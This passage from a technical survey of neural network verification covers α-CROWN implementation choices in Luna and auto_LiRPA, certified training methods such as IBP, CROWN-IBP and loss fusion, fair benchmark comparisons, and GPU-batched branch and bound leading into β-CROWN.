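The description of α-CROWN leaves many decisions to the programmer, including how many slopes to create and what to do when an intermediate bound gets worse. LeCates and Wu document their decisions for Luna, a C++ implementation they wrote because existing ones were only available in Python. Verifiers written in C++ can link to Luna directly. Luna uses the C++ version of PyTorch's tensor library, which computes the gradients automatically.

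Luna and auto_LiRPA both run CROWN once and start from the slopes it selects. auto_LiRPA's other defaults, listed in its *Bound Options*, include the Adam optimiser, a step size of 0.5 that shrinks by 2% per round, and keeping the best result instead of the last. Adam scales each slope's step separately, and its first steps are about as large as the step size. A slope can therefore cross its whole range in two or three rounds, so the bound may get worse before it improves.

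**Separate slopes for each starting layer.** The best slope for a neuron depends on the quantity being bounded. Suppose again that h = x1 + x2, and that two later neurons receive ReLU(h) and ReLU(h) − h. Their lower bounds are −2α and −2(1 − α). If both use the same α, the bounds always add up to −2, but separate slopes of 0 and 1 raise both bounds to 0, the exact minimum.

Luna stores a set of slopes for each pair of a ReLU layer and the layer where the backward pass began. auto_LiRPA can give each neuron it bounds its own set. For the earlier network of ten layers with 1,000 neurons each, this could require 45 million slopes for the lower bounds alone, if every neuron were unstable. An option that makes all neurons in a starting layer share one set cuts this to 45,000 and, according to auto_LiRPA, loosens the bounds slightly. Branch and bound needs even more memory, because every subproblem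 needs its own slopes.

A stable ReLU is already linear, so it has no slope to tune. When a backward pass first reaches a layer, Luna checks the interval bounds and creates slopes only for the neurons that those bounds leave unstable.

**Separate runs for lower and upper bounds.** Upper bounds can also depend on the slopes of the lower lines, so the lower and upper bounds can need different slopes. In the last example, replacing ReLU(h) − h with h − ReLU(h) turns the second lower bound into an upper bound of 2(1 − α), and the two bounds still need different values of α. Luna tunes each direction in its own run with its own slopes. This roughly doubles the work when a user needs both bounds, but a robustness proof needs only one.

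**Intermediate bounds that never get worse.** Luna's objective contains only the output bounds, so a step that improves them may loosen some intermediate bounds and lead to looser output bounds in later rounds. LeCates and Wu considered adding the intermediate bounds to the objective, but this would have required weights to balance the two goals, and good weights could differ between networks.

Luna keeps the tightest value found so far for each intermediate bound. If the stored lower limit is −2 and a new round computes −2.5, Luna uses −2, because both limits are valid and −2 is tighter.

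An ordinary maximum would cause a problem for the gradient. While the stored value is in use, changing the slopes slightly has no effect on the maximum, so the slopes behind the −2.5 would get a zero gradient and might never recover. Luna uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the computed limit l̂ with

max(l_ref, l̂) − l̂ + l̂,

where l_ref is the stored limit and PyTorch treats the first two terms as constants. The value is the maximum, but the gradient is that of l̂ alone. This is not the true gradient of the value, but an inaccurate gradient can only affect tightness. auto_LiRPA has an option that also keeps the tighter of a computed bound and a reference bound.

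### Luna compared with auto_LiRPA

LeCates and Wu's earlier CPU and GPU runs also allow a comparison of the two tools on the 11 benchmark sets, which come from VNN-COMP 2025. Both tools used 20 rounds of tuning, a step size of 0.5 and otherwise default settings. The table gives the average width of the output bounds in the GPU runs (narrower is better) and the average time per problem in seconds.

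| Benchmark | Problems | Luna width | auto_LiRPA width | Luna CPU | auto_LiRPA CPU | Luna GPU | auto_LiRPA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 185 | 863.74 | 879.27 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Cersyve | 12 | 4.27 | 4.38 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 44.9 | 136.6 | 13.3 | 25.4 |
| Collins RUL | 62 | 35.80 | 35.98 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| CORA | 60 | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 11.9 |
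| LinearizeNN | 60 | 43.44 | 48.35 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 5.42 | 5.42 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Metaroom | 100 | 12.78 | 13.17 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| safeNLP | 1,046 | 18.82 | 18.82 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| SAT ReLU | 98 | 58.99 | 58.99 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 293.12 | 303.24 | 18.6 | 45.0 | 14.5 | 21.2 |

On CPUs, Luna returned bounds in time for 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Most of the difference came from CIFAR-100, and the rest from TLLVerifyBench (32 against 20) and Metaroom (100 against 95). With the GPU, both tools returned bounds in time for every problem, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. These counts include problems where the bounds didn't prove the property. LeCates and Wu don't report how many properties each tool proved, so the practical value of the tighter bounds is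 unclear.

The differences in width are mostly small. In the GPU runs, Luna's bounds were narrower on six sets, equal on four and wider on one. The largest gap was 10%, on LinearizeNN. A few problems can dominate an average. The CPU runs leave out the five Metaroom problems that auto_LiRPA didn't finish, and Metaroom's average width in those runs was only 0.16 for both tools. The five omitted problems must therefore account for nearly all of Metaroom's width in the table.

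Much of Luna's speed advantage comes from starting up faster. On two tiny networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, mainly to start Python and load PyTorch. If these figures are subtracted from the CPU times, auto_LiRPA is faster on MalBeWare (0.5 seconds against about 3.7), CORA, Collins RUL, LinearizeNN and Metaroom. Luna is still clearly faster on CIFAR-100 (44 seconds against 132) and TLLVerifyBench (18 against 40).

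This subtraction is rough, but it suggests that the averages on small networks are a poor measure of the speed of the bound computation. Start-up time matters when a program launches the tool for every problem, but a verifier that loads the library once can compute thousands of bounds without repeating it.

The default settings also complicate the comparison. According to its documentation, auto_LiRPA tunes only the last layer's bounds by default, while Luna tunes the intermediate bounds too. If LeCates and Wu left that setting unchanged, Luna tuned more bounds than auto_LiRPA did, which could partly explain why its bounds were narrower. They attribute the narrower bounds to their implementation choices, but they report no runs with individual choices switched off.

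Luna also covers much less than auto_LiRPA. It supports fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and a few operations that rearrange data. It can tune slopes only for ReLU, and it lacks the softmax and multiplication of variables that transformers need. It has no branch and bound, so it can't verify or refute a property when its bounds are inconclusive. LeCates and Wu are working on connecting it to Marabou, a complete verifier.

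### Other activation functions

For a ReLU, every lower line passes through the origin, so changing the slope can't make it invalid. For a curved function such as the sigmoid, a new slope also needs a new offset. Kern and colleagues handle this in a method called SLiR by computing the offset from the slope. For an upper line with slope m over the interval from l to u, the offset is

b(m) = max over x of (f(x) − mx).

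This shifts the line up until it just touches the curve f, so the bound is sound for any slope. For a sigmoid, the maximum lies at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve's slope equals m, which leaves at most four points to check. For functions without such a formula, SLiR encloses the curve between two sets of straight segments once, before tuning begins, and computes the offsets from those segments.

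For the sigmoid between −2 and 2, DeepPoly's two lines have a slope of 0.105 and are 0.34 apart. With a slope of 0.2, the shift gives the lines 0.2x + 0.531 above the curve and 0.2x + 0.469 below it, which are only 0.06 apart.

Clamping works less well here because the useful range of slopes differs from neuron to neuron. In one example with the LogLog activation, the range is only 0.057 to 0.125, so an ordinary gradient step can jump across it. SLiR instead tunes an unrestricted number for each line and maps it smoothly into that neuron's range.

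Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional MNIST networks, with 100 images for each:

| Activation | α-CROWN before tuning | α-CROWN after | SLiR before tuning | SLiR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Mish | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |

For Mish and LiSHT, the starting lines mattered far more than the tuning. auto_LiRPA builds Mish from simpler functions, and tuning did little to tighten the loose bounds that result. SLiR implements the activation functions that both methods support in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 for α-CROWN. However, SLiR was slower on most of the networks, and took 6,940 seconds on the LiSHT network while α-CROWN took 3,625.

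### What better slopes cannot fix

In the two-input example, the upper bound on z is 3 and the true maximum is 2. Tuning can't close this gap because both coefficients are positive, so the pass uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, identify another limit. If the inputs to a single ReLU layer can take any values in a box, α-CROWN's best slopes give the exact minimum of a linear function of that layer's outputs. The bounds are loose because the values the layer can actually receive usually fill only part of the box.

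This matters most when the perturbation has a limited Euclidean length, so that the input region is a ball. In 1,000 dimensions, the corners of the box around a ball are about 32 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues keep more of the region's true shape and tune the bounding lines to fit it. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a maximum perturbation length of 32/255, α-CROWN proved robustness for 0.5% of the images, taking 2.5 seconds per image. Their method proved it for 39.5%, taking 25 seconds per image. Attacks found adversarial images for 36.5%, so no sound method could have proved robustness for more than 63.5%.

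## Training networks through their bounds

α-CROWN tunes the relaxation slopes of a fixed network. Certified training applies the same kind of gradient computation to the weights, so the network itself changes until its bounds are tight enough to prove something. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each image, while certified training lowers an upper limit on the loss over every permitted version of the image.

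### The worst-case loss

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, start from the goal

min over θ of the average, over the training images, of (max over x in the region of L(x, y; θ)),

where θ stands for the weights, y is the correct class and L is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at the worst input that an attack such as PGD finds, but a stronger attack might find a worse one. Certified training uses an upper limit instead:

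1. Append the matrix C to the network, so that each output is a margin mᵢ, the score of the correct class minus the score of class i.
2. Compute a lower bound on each margin over the region.
3. Put these bounds into the cross-entropy, which gives log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes.
4. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights and take a gradient step.

The loss falls when any margin grows, so lower bounds on the margins give an upper bound on the loss.

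Suppose a three-class network has margins of 3 and 2 on an unaltered image. Its ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻²), or 0.17. If the lower bounds on these margins over the region are 1 and −0.5, the worst-case loss is 1.10. The derivatives of this loss with respect to the two bounds are −0.12 and −0.55, so the gradient step mostly raises the second margin, which is not yet proved positive.

For a network with a single affine layer, the lower bound on a margin is the margin at the centre of the box minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Certified training therefore penalises large weights. In a deeper network, training with IBP penalises products of absolute weights, even where the signed products would cancel.

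IBP bounds are extremely loose at the start of training, and training on them alone often diverges. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero and minimised a mixture,

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0.

### Which bounds a training step can afford

As the earlier estimates for ConvBig suggest, full CROWN is far too slow for training, where every image needs new bounds in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Memory is just as much of a problem, because an ordinary run of the network keeps one number per neuron for each image until PyTorch has computed the gradient, while CROWN's backward pass keeps one per neuron for every quantity it bounds.

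Zhang and colleagues report that training with linear bounds could take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. On a small four-layer MNIST network, one such method took eight times as long as their own and used four times the memory, even with random projections to make it more efficient.

Their method, CROWN-IBP, mixes plain IBP bounds with those from the hybrid that runs one backward pass at the end. The bound on each margin is

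(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound.

Both parts are valid lower bounds, so the mixture is too. Training usually starts with β = 1, when IBP is loosest, and ends with β = 0. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, this raised the share of test images proved robust from 44.1% with IBP to 54.0%.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives training times in multiples of T, the time for an ordinary training step. IBP takes 2T, and CROWN-IBP takes 4T with a shortcut called loss fusion. An attack with M steps adds about M·T, so adversarial training can take longer than either.

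### Loss fusion

Without the shortcut, the backward pass in CROWN-IBP carries one row for each class. Xu and colleagues removed this factor by treating the loss as part of the computational graph. The cross-entropy equals log S, where

S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ).

S is a single number, so its coefficient matrix has a single row. The computation works as follows:

1. Use IBP to find limits l and u on each −mᵢ.
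2. Replace each exponential with the straight line through its values at l and u. The exponential curves upwards, so this line lies above it.
3. Add the lines to get one linear expression in the margins, and run one backward pass from it.
4. Take the logarithm of the resulting upper bound.

The backward pass does about 10 times less work for 10 classes, 200 times less for 200 classes and 1,000 times less for 1,000 classes. The saving over a whole training step is smaller, because the IBP pass and the rest of the step still take the same time. Xu and colleagues measured the time per epoch and the total GPU memory on four NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti cards, with batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Tiny ImageNet:

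| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | CROWN-IBP, loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 15 s, 4.7 GB | 32 s, 11.3 GB | 133 s, 43.7 GB | 56 s, 18.6 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 19 s, 7.2 GB | 44 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 75 s, 22.0 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet | CNN-7 | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
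| Tiny ImageNet | ResNeXt | 93 s, 4.3 GB | 191 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 338 s, 11.7 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39.1 GB |

With ten classes, loss fusion made training about twice as fast. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of the four networks tested could not run without fusion even with one image per GPU. The other two could run without it with batches of 12. In a second set of measurements, which used the largest batch that fitted in each case, an epoch for CNN-7 took 4,344 seconds without fusion and 98 seconds with it. The speedups on the two networks that could run without fusion were 44 and 47 times, less than the two orders of magnitude given in the paper's introduction.

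Loss fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose two wrong classes have −m₁ = x and −m₂ = −x, with x between −1 and 1, so the loss is ln S, where S = 1 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ. Bounding the margins separately allows both x and −x to equal 1 at once, which gives S ≤ 1 + 2e = 6.44 and a loss of at most 1.86. Fusion bounds each exponential e^q from above by the line 1.175q + 1.543, where q is x or −x. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, so S ≤ 4.09 and the loss is at most 1.41, which is its exact maximum.

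Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never loosens the bound if both versions start from the same limits on the margins. They note that the limits differ in practice. Fusion uses IBP limits to draw its lines, while the version without fusion bounds each margin with a backward pass. If IBP could only limit x and −x to between −3 and 3 in the example, the fused bound on the loss would be 3.05, much worse than 1.86.

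### Results with 200 and 1,000 classes

Loss fusion allowed Xu and colleagues to be the first to train with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and on 1,000-class ImageNet with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. With ε = 1/255, their best Tiny ImageNet network classified 27.8% of the test images correctly, and they proved it robust on 15.9%. The same network trained with IBP reached 26.5% and 14.9%.

On the reduced ImageNet, they reached 16.2% and 8.7%, compared with 16.0% and 6.1% for an earlier IBP network by Gowal and colleagues. Different architectures may explain some of the gap.

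The four GPUs had 44 GB of memory in total, whereas earlier CROWN-IBP experiments had used 32 Google TPU cores with up to 512 GB. Training was still slow, since at the measured speed the WideResNet would take about 70 hours to complete the 400 epochs over which ε rose on Tiny ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues trained with IBP alone in the final epochs and computed all the certified accuracies with IBP. The linear bounds therefore helped only by guiding earlier training towards weights that suited IBP.

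Certified training also made the LSTM text classifier verifiable. Linear bounds could not prove any of its answers robust after ordinary training. After certified training against one synonym replacement, linear bounds proved 79.0% of its answers robust to one replacement and 78.6% robust to six, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.3%. The two robust figures are close because the final epochs used IBP, which covered replacing every word at once. When Xu and colleagues used linear bounds throughout training, the robust figures were 77.3% and 72.0%.

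### Training software and shorter schedules

DiffAI, from the ETH Zurich group, was an early system for certified training. It makes abstract interpretation differentiable, which lets a program train a network on the shapes an analyser computes for it. The first attempts at such training had handled at most two convolutional layers, but *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended DiffAI to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. The paper also added layers that adjust the precision of the analysis partway through a network, and a small language for combining ordinary and worst-case losses. *PaRoT* (2020) built another training framework on the same approach.

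auto_LiRPA can divide each training batch among several GPUs, but long schedules remained a problem. Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and increased ε over 800 of them.

One cause is weight initialization. A common rule for a neuron with n inputs is to draw random weights with variance 2/n. Positive and negative terms then mostly cancel, which keeps ordinary activations at a steady size. Interval radii are multiplied by absolute weights, so their terms can't cancel. These absolute weights add up to about 1.2√n, so an affine layer with 576 inputs per neuron makes an interval about 29 times wider. Even if each ReLU then halves the width, six such layers make the interval about ten million times wider.

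In 2021, Shi, Wang and colleagues changed the starting weights to keep this growth constant. As Mao and colleagues describe, Shi and Wang's team also added a penalty that controls how many neurons are active, and put batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread over a batch, before every ReLU. Later IBP-based methods adopted these changes.

CTBench, the library by Mao and colleagues, trains networks for 240 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its CROWN-IBP run took just under six hours on one RTX 2080 Ti. Based on the epoch times in the table, training CNN-7 on the older schedule would take roughly 14 hours on four slightly older GPUs.

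### Why looser bounds can train better networks

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods, even though its bounds are the loosest. Tighter bounds might be expected to train better networks because they give a better estimate of the worst-case loss.

A network's weights adapt to the bounds used in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3, IBP proved 89.3% of the test images robust, while CROWN proved only 34.7%. Linear bounds can be looser than intervals because a lower line with slope 1 falls below zero for negative inputs, while IBP's lower bound on a ReLU's output is never below zero.

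Better bounds also offer little improvement for networks trained this way. Mao and colleagues sampled altered inputs for an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network and found that at least 0.97% of its neurons were unstable, while the IBP bounds showed that at most 1.26% were.

Tighter bounds can also be harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to loss surfaces with jumps and high sensitivity to small changes in the weights. The earlier network ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how a jump arises. Adding a tiny positive constant to both ReLU inputs makes u slightly larger than |l|, so CROWN selects slope 1 and its lower bound is close to −2. With a tiny negative constant, CROWN selects slope 0 and the bound becomes 0. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases.

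Zhang and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that an older linear method may restrict the network too strongly at large ε. When they trained with this method, the weights stopped growing and then shrank slightly as ε increased, while the share of unproved images rose.

IBP also restricts networks, and newer methods reduce this effect. SABR (2023) uses PGD to find an adversarial input and applies IBP only to a small box around it. MTL-IBP (2024) minimises a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss on an adversarial image, and the weight on the IBP loss can be as low as 0.01. Neither method's training loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the final proofs are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

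These methods depend on a strong verifier. Mao and colleagues used IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BaB to check networks trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. MN-BaB is a complete verifier that uses branch and bound, and it had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Proved by IBP | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
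| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy of the four, although it would look almost useless if judged by IBP alone. Faster complete verifiers therefore changed which networks were worth training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the same combination of IBP for training and tighter bounds inside branch and bound.

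The stronger verification is expensive. On one NVIDIA L4 GPU, the MTL-IBP network took 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify.

### What fair comparisons changed

Researchers often compared a new training method with published figures for older ones, which had used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. CTBench implements the methods in one code base, uses the same architecture and verifier for all of them, and tunes each one.

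Mao and colleagues also found errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation. When a program split a batch to save memory, it computed the averages from each part instead of the whole batch. Some code also changed the averages between the attack and the loss calculation, so the attack targeted a slightly different network.

The effect of these corrections is hard to determine. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, CTBench's code raised certified accuracy only from 93.10% to 93.18% with the published settings, and tuning then raised it to 93.80%. But on a smaller network, IBP reached 92.9% in CTBench and 81.8% in an earlier code base with the same settings. Mao and colleagues say the effects of code and tuning can't be fully separated, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

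Most methods can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single result per method can mislead. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore ran an automatic search of 300 training runs for each method and setting. They kept every network that no other network beat on both measures, then verified the selected networks with α,β-CROWN.

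Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks per method for comparison with earlier work, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Earlier publications | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
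| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
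| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed. Well-tuned plain IBP matches the newest methods in certified accuracy, although their standard accuracy is a few points higher. At smaller values of ε, the newer methods have a real advantage, but older comparisons overstated some of the gaps. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 9.3 points in an older comparison to 3.6 in a newer one.

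CTBench did not settle the rankings either. It ranked SABR below CROWN-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, but SABR scored 6.7 points higher than CROWN-IBP in the later search. The results probably differ because CTBench mostly kept the published size of SABR's small box, which Kaulen and colleagues found to be one of the most influential settings.

CROWN-IBP improved partly because Kaulen and colleagues restored the gradual shift from ordinary to worst-case loss, which later work had dropped. They also switched off loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. Training without fusion is computationally feasible there because the dataset has only ten classes. The better results are consistent with the warning about IBP's limits, though they don't test that explanation.

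All of these figures somewhat overestimate performance on new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues followed that practice for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The results were almost always worse, though some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

Verifying the selected SABR and MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 took 2,896 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 435 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest. Certifiably trained networks are also used to test verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark set of them.

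### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mao and colleagues report that the architecture used in these comparisons reaches 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The best certified networks in the table reach about 80% at ε = 2/255 and 55% at ε = 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training reaches 48.0%, and the best certified networks reach about 40%. The gap nearly disappears on easy tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reaches 99.2%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and its certified accuracy is 98.4%.

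Adversarial training reduces accuracy less than training through bounds does, but verifiers can prove almost none of the resulting networks' predictions robust. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 88.7% of images correctly, and 72.4% correctly under attack at ε = 2/255. The verifier MN-BaB could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each.

Better verifiers could still raise certified accuracy at small ε. The MTL-IBP network in CTBench withstood attacks on 67.7% of images, 3.3 points more than MN-BaB could prove robust. At ε = 8/255, the IBP network withstood attacks on 35.5% of images, and MN-BaB proved 35.3% robust. A perfect verifier could add only 0.2 points to that result, so any large improvement has to come from training a different network.

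## Bounding thousands of subproblems at once

The best certified networks in the previous section depend on complete verifiers, which can produce hundreds of thousands of subproblems for a single image through branch and bound. Until about 2020, most complete verifiers worked through these subproblems one at a time on a CPU. Newer verifiers bound them in large batches on a GPU.

### Why linear programs left the GPU idle

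Early branch-and-bound verifiers bounded each subproblem with a linear program. The program contained an equation for every affine layer, three inequalities bounding every unstable ReLU, and one inequality for every earlier split. Its bounds were fairly tight, and the solver could also detect splits that contradicted each other.

A standard solver works through a long series of dependent steps, which gives a GPU little to do in parallel. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues report that BaBSR, a verifier that relies on such a solver, could effectively use only one CPU core. A later verifier, GNN, used a GPU only to run the graph neural network that chose the next neuron to split. It still computed its bounds by solving linear programs on the CPU. Both verifiers split one subproblem per step, so they never had a batch of work to give a GPU.

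On the easiest group of problems in *Fast and Complete*, BaBSR averaged 0.9 seconds per branch. The batched verifier needed more than four times as many branches but took less than 0.005 seconds for each.

### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

A verifier can split the input box by halving the range of one input. Neurons that depend on this input then tend to have narrower ranges, so their bounding lines fit better. The verifier can instead split an unstable ReLU with input y into the cases y ≥ 0 and y < 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation.

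The earlier network z = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2), with y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, illustrates both. Suppose the property is that z never exceeds 2.5. Without splitting, the upper bound is 3, which is too loose to prove the property.

| Neuron splits | Upper bound on z | Input splits | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 < 0 | 2 | x1 ≤ 0 | 1.33 |
| y1 ≥ 0 | 3 | x1 ≥ 0 | 2.67 |
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 < 0 | 2 | x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 |
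| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0 | 2 | x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 |

Either way, the first split resolves one half of the problem and the second resolves the rest. The neuron splits give the exact maximum of 2, while the input splits would need ever smaller boxes to approach it.

The number of inputs usually determines which kind of split is practical. Input splits work well when a network has few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image once would give 2^3072 boxes. Neuron splits can also produce 2^N subproblems for N unstable neurons, but many branches end long before every neuron has been split.

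Input splits also suit networks with curved activation functions. A verifier can split the input range of a sigmoid, but the function is still curved on both sides of the split. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that completeness is hard to guarantee for such functions. According to Ecosyste.ms, auto_LiRPA gained support for splitting general nonlinear functions in September 2023.

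### The batched loop

Suppose that the property holds when the network's output is positive. The verifier first bounds the original problem with α-CROWN. If the lower bound is not positive, it puts the problem on a list and repeats these steps:

1. Take up to n subproblems from the list.
2. Choose an unstable neuron in each one and split on it, which gives up to 2n new subproblems.
3. Stack their intermediate bounds and slopes into tensors, arrays with one dimension for the subproblem and others for the neurons.
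4. Run one backward bound pass for the whole batch, and tune the slopes for a few rounds.
5. Discard every subproblem with a positive lower bound, and return the others to the list.

The property holds once the list is empty. Each linear bound also gives the verifier a candidate counterexample, the input where that bound is lowest. If the real network's output is negative there, the property is false and the search ends.

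The subproblems share the same weights and differ only in their bounds and slopes. A pass from a single output uses each weight it reads from memory for one row, but a pass over 512 stacked subproblems can use each weight for 512 rows. The GPU then spends less of its time waiting for data, as in NVIDIA's earlier example.

Bounding thousands of subproblems at once depends on keeping the computation for each one small. Recomputing all intermediate bounds would require a pass from every hidden layer for every subproblem. Wang and colleagues instead compute these bounds once for the original problem and then update only those of the neurons they split. The resulting bounds are looser, but they found that covering more subproblems made up for this on most networks.

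A batch also takes time to fill. If each subproblem splits in two every round, the list takes ten rounds to grow from one subproblem to 1,024. Xu and colleagues point out that a verifier can instead split one subproblem on several neurons at once, which fills the batch sooner.

Even with batching, verifiers still need to go down each branch step by step. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise verifiers for bounding every subproblem along a branch in order. They instead move along the branch in exponential steps to find the depth at which proofs begin to succeed, which skips many of the subproblems in between.

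The graph must also accept any batch size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that auto_LiRPA's tracing had fixed the batch size at one in some of a transformer's reshaping operations, so the verifier failed when branch and bound enlarged the batch. They had to correct three types of operation.

By 2026, batching had become ordinary. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies networks against attacks that alter only a few pixels, describes it as routine GPU practice and does not claim it as a contribution.

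### What a neuron split leaves out

A neuron split makes one ReLU linear and restricts the inputs to those that put the neuron on the chosen side of zero. CROWN uses the linearity but not the restriction, because it still minimises its final linear function over the whole input box.

Xu and colleagues show the consequence with a very small network. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

f = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), where h1 = h2 = x.

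The output is always 0, so a complete verifier should be able to prove that f ≥ 0. If both neurons are on the same side of zero, CROWN gives the exact answer. But for the subproblem with h1 < 0 and h2 ≥ 0, f becomes −x, and CROWN returns the lower bound −1. No input satisfies both conditions, but the verifier has no neurons left to split, so it can't finish the proof.

Branch and bound with CROWN alone is therefore incomplete. *Fast and Complete* solved this by using linear programs as a last resort, when the list reached 12,000 subproblems. If a linear program decided a subproblem, the verifier next tried the larger problem it was split from, because deciding that one would remove all of its subproblems from the list.

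### The multiplier in β-CROWN

β-CROWN makes this last resort unnecessary by putting the split constraint into the backward pass. Take a neuron with input h and the subproblem h < 0. For any number β ≥ 0, the product βh is never positive there, so

f ≥ f + βh.

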